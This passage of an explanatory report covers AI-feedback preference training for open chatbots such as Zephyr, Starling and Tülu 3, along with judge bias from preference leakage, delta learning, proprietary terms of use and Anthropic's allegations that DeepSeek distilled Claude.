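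In *Starling-RM-34B*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues later tested this reward model on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots. It gave the higher score to the answer voters preferred 76.2% of the time, so training on GPT-4's rankings had helped it predict human preferences too. Some of that ability may have come from Meta's annotators, though, since the reward model was built from Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had already trained on human preferences.

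For the last step, Zhu and colleagues used advantage-induced policy alignment (APA), a reinforcement learning method that serves the same purpose as PPO. The chatbot's MT-Bench score rose from 7.81 to 8.09 and its AlpacaEval win rate from 88.51% to 91.99%. The group announced that Starling had outperformed every model on MT-Bench except GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Its lead over Claude 2 was 0.03, or about five points over 160 graded answers. As with UltraLM, reinforcement learning mostly changed how the model answered. Its MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 63.9%, and The Decoder reports that its math and coding scores stayed level or declined slightly.

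Zephyr's method is simpler. DPO needs only the model in training and a frozen copy of the SFT model, and it learns from a fixed set of answers that other chatbots wrote. Starling's method also needs a reward model to score new answers that the chatbot writes throughout training. The chatbot therefore gets feedback on its own current answers, including mistakes that no other model made, but the method risks over-optimization. The two projects' results don't show which method is better, because OpenChat scored higher on MT-Bench before Starling's training than Zephyr did after its own, and the preference data also differed.

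### GPT-4 as both annotator and judge

The main objection to both sets of results is that GPT-4 chose the preferred answers in training and then graded the finished models. Tunstall and colleagues call this their study's main limitation, since GPT-4 is "known to be biased towards models distilled from it" and towards wordy answers that may be wrong. In *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues warn that their reward model probably shares GPT-4's bias towards longer answers and certain formats. They interpret Starling's scores as evidence that a model can improve as measured by GPT-4's preferences, and suggest adding high-quality human data to match what people want.

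In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much judges favor models trained on a related model's answers. They had three teachers, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each teacher's answers. They compared pairs of these students on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, using each of the pair's two teachers as a judge.

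The leakage score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under both teachers. If two students each win 60% of the time under their own teacher and 40% under the other's, each student's average is 50%. Each student's win rate under its own teacher is then 20% higher than its average, so the score is 20%. A score of zero means the two teachers agree.

| Teachers, also serving as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
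|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias was large in every pairing that included Gemini and almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama. The method detects only differences between two judges' preferences, so GPT-4o and Llama could still share a bias that cancels out.

Judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small text classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The students had therefore picked up recognizable patterns from their teachers. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers in a different style while keeping the content, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, which means much of the bias was a response to style.

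Leakage was weaker in the conditions closest to Zephyr's. Zephyr imitated GPT-3.5 and was judged by GPT-4. The leakage score fell to 2.8% when the teacher and judge came from different generations of the same family. To test DPO, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on human-written data, sampled two answers to each prompt, had each teacher pick the better one, and trained on the resulting pairs. The score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when students imitated the teachers' answers. SFT copies the teacher's wording and layout, while a preference label conveys only the teacher's choice between two texts it did not write.

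In an even contest, a score of 5.2% means that a student wins 52.6% of the time when its own teacher is the judge and 47.4% when the other teacher is. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that bias would add only about one point to a 90% win rate. Zephyr gained five points on AlpacaEval from dDPO and Starling gained three and a half from reinforcement learning, so leakage would explain only a small part of either gain. The true effect could be larger, because AlpacaEval 2.0 corrects for much of the influence of length, unlike the original test, and Li and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning against a reward model.

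They also compared GPT-4's judgments with human ones on comparisons involving GPT-4's student models, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. The rate at which GPT-4 chose the student when people preferred its opponent was 17.8 percentage points higher than the rate of the reverse error. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate calibration set reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

### How people ranked the two models

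On Chatbot Arena, visitors send a prompt to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from LMSYS, which runs the site, gives ratings for Zephyr and Starling as of December 2023. The ratings work like those in chess, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena rating | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
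| Starling-7B | 8.09 | 91.99% | 1083 | 2,250 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 7.81 | 88.51% | 1077 | 4,662 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 6.86 | 92.66% | 1069 | 8,659 |
| Zephyr-7B | 7.34 | 90.60% | 1045 | 8,412 |

People preferred Llama 2 Chat 70B to Zephyr, which contradicts the headline result on MT-Bench. The 24-point rating gap means Llama 2 would win about 53% of their contests, and with more than 8,000 votes for each model, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Zephyr's result is still strong for a model a tenth the size, trained in a few hours.

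Starling rated above Llama 2, but only six points above OpenChat, the model it started from. A six-point gap corresponds to a win rate of 51%, and with so few votes it could easily be due to chance. Reinforcement learning had clearly raised Starling's scores when GPT-4 was the judge, but this early count showed almost no benefit for human users.

The group's next model, *Starling-LM-7B-beta*, did better. Zhu, Frick and colleagues started from a newer version of OpenChat, replaced APA with PPO, and used a 34-billion-parameter reward model that agreed with Arena voters 80.7% of the time. The MT-Bench score barely changed, at 8.12. *Polyrating* (2024), a statistical analysis of Arena votes, estimates ratings for different types of question. On English questions, it rated Starling-beta at 1130 and the newer OpenChat at 1111, although their base ratings were almost equal.

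Language models other than GPT-4 also preferred the second Starling, Starling-beta. In *Decentralized Arena* (2025), which combines the verdicts of many model judges, Starling-beta averaged 52.3 across nine categories, above its starting model's 47.4. The first Starling averaged 42.0, below the 45.3 of the OpenChat model it came from. Zephyr averaged 14.6, lower than even Llama 2 7B Chat's 20.4.

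Human and model judges disagree partly because length influences model judges more. *Polyrating* also estimates that, after accounting for the overall strength of the two chatbots, doubling an answer's length adds about 39 rating points with human voters and 76 with model judges. If two chatbots were equally strong, the one whose answers were twice as long would win about 56% of the time with human voters and 61% with model judges.

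## Whether the feedback caused the gains, and whether GPT-4 was needed

Zephyr first imitated GPT-3.5's answers and then learned from GPT-4's preferences. Its scores rose in the second stage, but that stage introduced both AI feedback and a stronger teacher. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether the stronger teacher explained the gain. If it did, developers could skip the preference comparisons and train their models to imitate GPT-4 directly.

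### Imitating GPT-4 instead of collecting its preferences

The group, from Stanford and the Toyota Research Institute, used single-turn prompts from ShareGPT and several pretrained models, including Llama 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained one version of each model with SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts, and another on GPT-4's answers. They trained a third with SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then with DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the other 90%. In a preliminary test on Llama 7B, SFT on more than 10% of the prompts had brought little further improvement.

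Each preference pair contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the model in training. Developers more often sample both answers from the model, but the researchers used this variant because it worked better and they wanted to give feedback the best chance of helping. For the same reason, they had GPT-4 judge the finished models on AlpacaEval with the prompt it had used to label the pairs.

Models fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's responses improved when they were then trained on GPT-4's feedback, in some cases by more than ten percentage points, though Llama 7B gained much less. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's responses alone matched or beat this two-stage pipeline for every pretrained model. When GPT-4 supplied both the responses and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing to fine-tuning alone. The results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

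To explain this, Sharma and colleagues built a toy problem with 100 possible answers. The student's answers clustered around the 40th percentile of quality and the teacher's around the 80th. Imitating the teacher earned a higher average reward than learning from 500,000 correctly labeled comparisons of the student's own answers, because those comparisons contained almost no excellent answers to reinforce. This explanation fits the first result better than the second. When GPT-4 was the teacher in both stages, every pair contained a GPT-4 answer, so a lack of good examples cannot be the whole explanation.

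The choice of pretrained model also mattered more than whose answers GPT-4 compared. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons after training on preferences between its own and GPT-3.5's answers, and 68.5% when Llama 7B's answers replaced its own. Llama won 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's. Swapping the data changed each model's score by about one standard error, while Mistral scored 23.5 points higher than Llama with either dataset.

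Feedback therefore helped substantially only when the pretrained model was strong enough and the annotator was more capable than the SFT teacher. Sharma and colleagues warned against extending this to human feedback. People paid to write answers in bulk may produce short or poorly informed ones, yet prefer detailed answers when they compare. Comparing is also easier than writing for people, but it can cost more for a language model, which has to read the prompt and both answers.

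GPT-4, as the judge, may have overrated the models that copied its style. The preference leakage experiments showed that judges' bias toward their own students is much stronger when the students imitated the judges' answers than when they were trained on the judges' preferences. The Claude experiment has the same weakness, since Claude judged its own students.

Zephyr's developers did not compare preference training with fine-tuning on GPT-4's own answers. They did test fine-tuning on UltraFeedback's top-rated answers, but many of those came from models weaker than GPT-4. Some of Zephyr's gain from feedback probably made up for its initial fine-tuning on text generated by GPT-3.5.

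### Learning from two weak answers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) found that preference pairs written by weak models can improve a stronger one, which should not happen if feedback only compensated for a weak teacher. The researchers, mostly from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), removed every UltraFeedback answer written by a model rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on Chatbot Arena. They trained two Llama 3 chatbots on the remaining data, called UltraFeedback-Weak. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

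| Training | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Training both models to imitate the chosen answers made them worse, but training them to prefer those answers to even weaker ones made them slightly better. The 8B model gained only 0.6 points, so the group's larger experiment is more convincing.

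That experiment started from Tülu 3, an open chatbot that Ai2 built on Llama 3. For its preference data, Ai2 had strong models answer 271,000 prompts and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score the answers. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the SFT model but used no annotator. Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model from Alibaba, generated every chosen answer, and the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B generated every rejected one. Generating these answers took about 6% as much computation as generating Ai2's. The group also tried two other pairs of small models.

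| Preference data for Tülu 3 8B | Average of 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 57.2 | 12.2 | 31.2 |
| Original data, scored by GPT-4o | 63.0 | 32.8 | 42.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 | 40.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 | 39.9 |

The new recipe's 0.4-point lead comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval 2, which a language model judges. On the other ten benchmarks, each dataset raised the average by about 4.3 points.

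The group also had GPT-4o relabel the pairs from the best small-model recipe. GPT-4o agreed with the rule "prefer the larger model" on 80.5% of the pairs. Training on its labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the rule's labels. Because both runs used the same answers and differed only in the labels, this is the most direct evidence that the expensive annotator was unnecessary here.

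### Why the difference can teach a stronger model

DPO trains a model to move from the rejected answer toward the chosen one, and the model can overshoot the chosen answer. Geng and colleagues showed this with bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B used 5.9 headings per answer before training. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO with three-heading answers chosen over two-heading ones raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. When both answers had three headings, the number barely changed. DPO can exaggerate a fault in the same way if the chosen answers have slightly more of it than the rejected ones.

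The paper also proves a version of the result for a simple classifier. An example is a list of numbers x, and its correct label depends on which side of a plane x falls. Each model is a direction θ, which is more accurate the smaller its angle to the correct direction θ\*. Training raises the probability of the stronger teacher's label and lowers that of the weaker teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. On average, the student moves in the direction

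θ_c / ‖θ_c‖ − θ_r / ‖θ_r‖

where θ_c is the stronger teacher and θ_r the weaker. Let α be the cosine of a model's angle to θ\*. The student's movement toward θ\* is then proportional to α_c − α_r, which is positive whenever the first teacher is better, however poor both are. A small step in this direction improves the student if

(α_c − α_r) · (1 − α₀²) > α₀ · s

where α₀ is the student's own cosine and s measures how closely the errors in the step line up with errors the student already makes. Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers 70% and 60%. Their cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the left side is about 0.096. With many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular and s is close to zero. Above 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the student.

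The proof assumes that the teachers' errors point in random directions, but real language models learn from overlapping text and share many mistakes. If both teachers make a mistake equally often, it mostly cancels out. The risk comes from faults, such as wordiness, that the student already has and that are more common in the stronger teacher than in the weaker one.

Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved as the quality gap between the paired answers grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. Training Tülu to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse. Geng and colleagues suggest this happened because both answers were far better than Tülu's own, and DPO lowered the probability of both.

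In the same experiments, DPO with answers from the 3B model beat SFT on answers from the 72B model, the reverse of what Sharma's group would predict. However, Sharma's group started with pretrained models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, while Tülu's SFT model had already imitated people and GPT-4o, so further imitation may have helped it less. The results still conflict, because feedback added almost nothing after imitation of GPT-4 in the earlier study and about six points here. The studies used different pairs and benchmarks, and neither isolates the cause.

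### How independent the small models were

Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on MATH, twice the Tülu SFT model's 31.2, so Tülu's improvement in mathematics may partly reflect a stronger teacher. The Llama pairs give cleaner evidence on GSM8K's word problems. Llama 3.2 3B scored slightly below the Tülu SFT model, 75.7 to 76.0, but training on the Llama pairs raised Tülu's score to 81.5.

The small models had also learned from larger ones. Meta used outputs from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B to train its 1B and 3B models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers trained small Qwen models on material from GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This doesn't establish that the Qwen models in Geng's experiment learned from GPT-4, but a small model's answers can pass on what it learned from a proprietary model. Tülu's SFT data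 also came partly from GPT-4o. The experiment therefore shows that developers can drop the proprietary annotator from preference training, but it doesn't show that they can match these scores without any proprietary model.

### Terms of use and human-labeled alternatives

Depending on a proprietary annotator also brings legal restrictions. As of November 2026, according to AsiaOne, OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without permission. Preference labels are model output, so these restrictions presumably cover them. The Berkeley group released Starling-beta under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, but on the condition that the model not be used to compete with OpenAI. Sharma and colleagues state in a footnote that the Toyota Research Institute used the GPT-4 and Claude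 data only for scientific evaluation and uses no data from either company internally.

NVIDIA gave these restrictions as a reason for paying people to label HelpSteer2, a preference dataset it released in 2024 under a license that allows commercial use. HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 pairs, and UltraFeedback has about 34 times as many. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 92.0% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers, and led the ranking that June. NVIDIA's base model also contributed to the score, since it had 340 billion parameters, far more than most open developers could afford to train.

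### The dispute over Claude as a reward model

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, had used Claude as an annotator. Anthropic said the campaign involved more than 150,000 exchanges. Some were grading tasks that "made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning", while others sought reasoning data or politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions. Anthropic attributed the traffic to DeepSeek using IP addresses, account metadata and similar evidence.

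DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are not many for preference labeling. UltraFeedback's design called for roughly half a million separate GPT-4 judgments, and only some of the alleged exchanges involved grading. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes a further 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July and alleges that two other Chinese companies, Zhipu and Xiaomi, used Claude to judge answers.

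Three US security agencies made similar accusations that month. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), and China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce defended distillation as a common, neutral technique that US companies also use. AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials had made the same defense in talks with the US in July and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft.

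The two sides disagree less about the technique than about access to it. Anthropic calls distillation "widely used and legitimate", but accuses the companies of using fraudulent accounts, breaking its terms and evading its ban on use in China. Many commentators were unsympathetic. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it trained on pirated books.

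### Mixing human labels, AI labels and open models

Developers can combine human and AI labels. For *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), researchers at Ai2 collected both kinds for about 10,000 pairs of responses, a dataset called MultiPref. They trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform when trained on a given mix of the two, then used it to decide which pairs people should label. Reward models trained on the resulting mix did 7–13% better on RewardBench than those trained on either source alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

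In 2025, the Chinese company Skywork had people check one set of labels for its Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models, and language models used those labels as a guide for curating a much larger set. The team collected 40 million preference pairs and trained on 26 million of them, far more than people could have labeled individually. Because the reward models have open weights, other developers can run them as annotators without sending data to OpenAI or Anthropic.

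Ai2 has also applied delta learning to its OLMo models, whose weights, training data and code it publishes. In Geng and colleagues' tests on the 7B version of OLMo 2, pairs from the two small Qwen models raised the average score from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the original preference data. For Olmo 3, released in November 2025, Ai2 paired chosen answers from Qwen3 32B with rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. Choosing answers by model size requires no annotator, but the larger Qwen model is still a strong teacher for a 7B student. For the chat version of Olmo 3, Ai2 also added pairs labeled by OpenAI's GPT-4.1.
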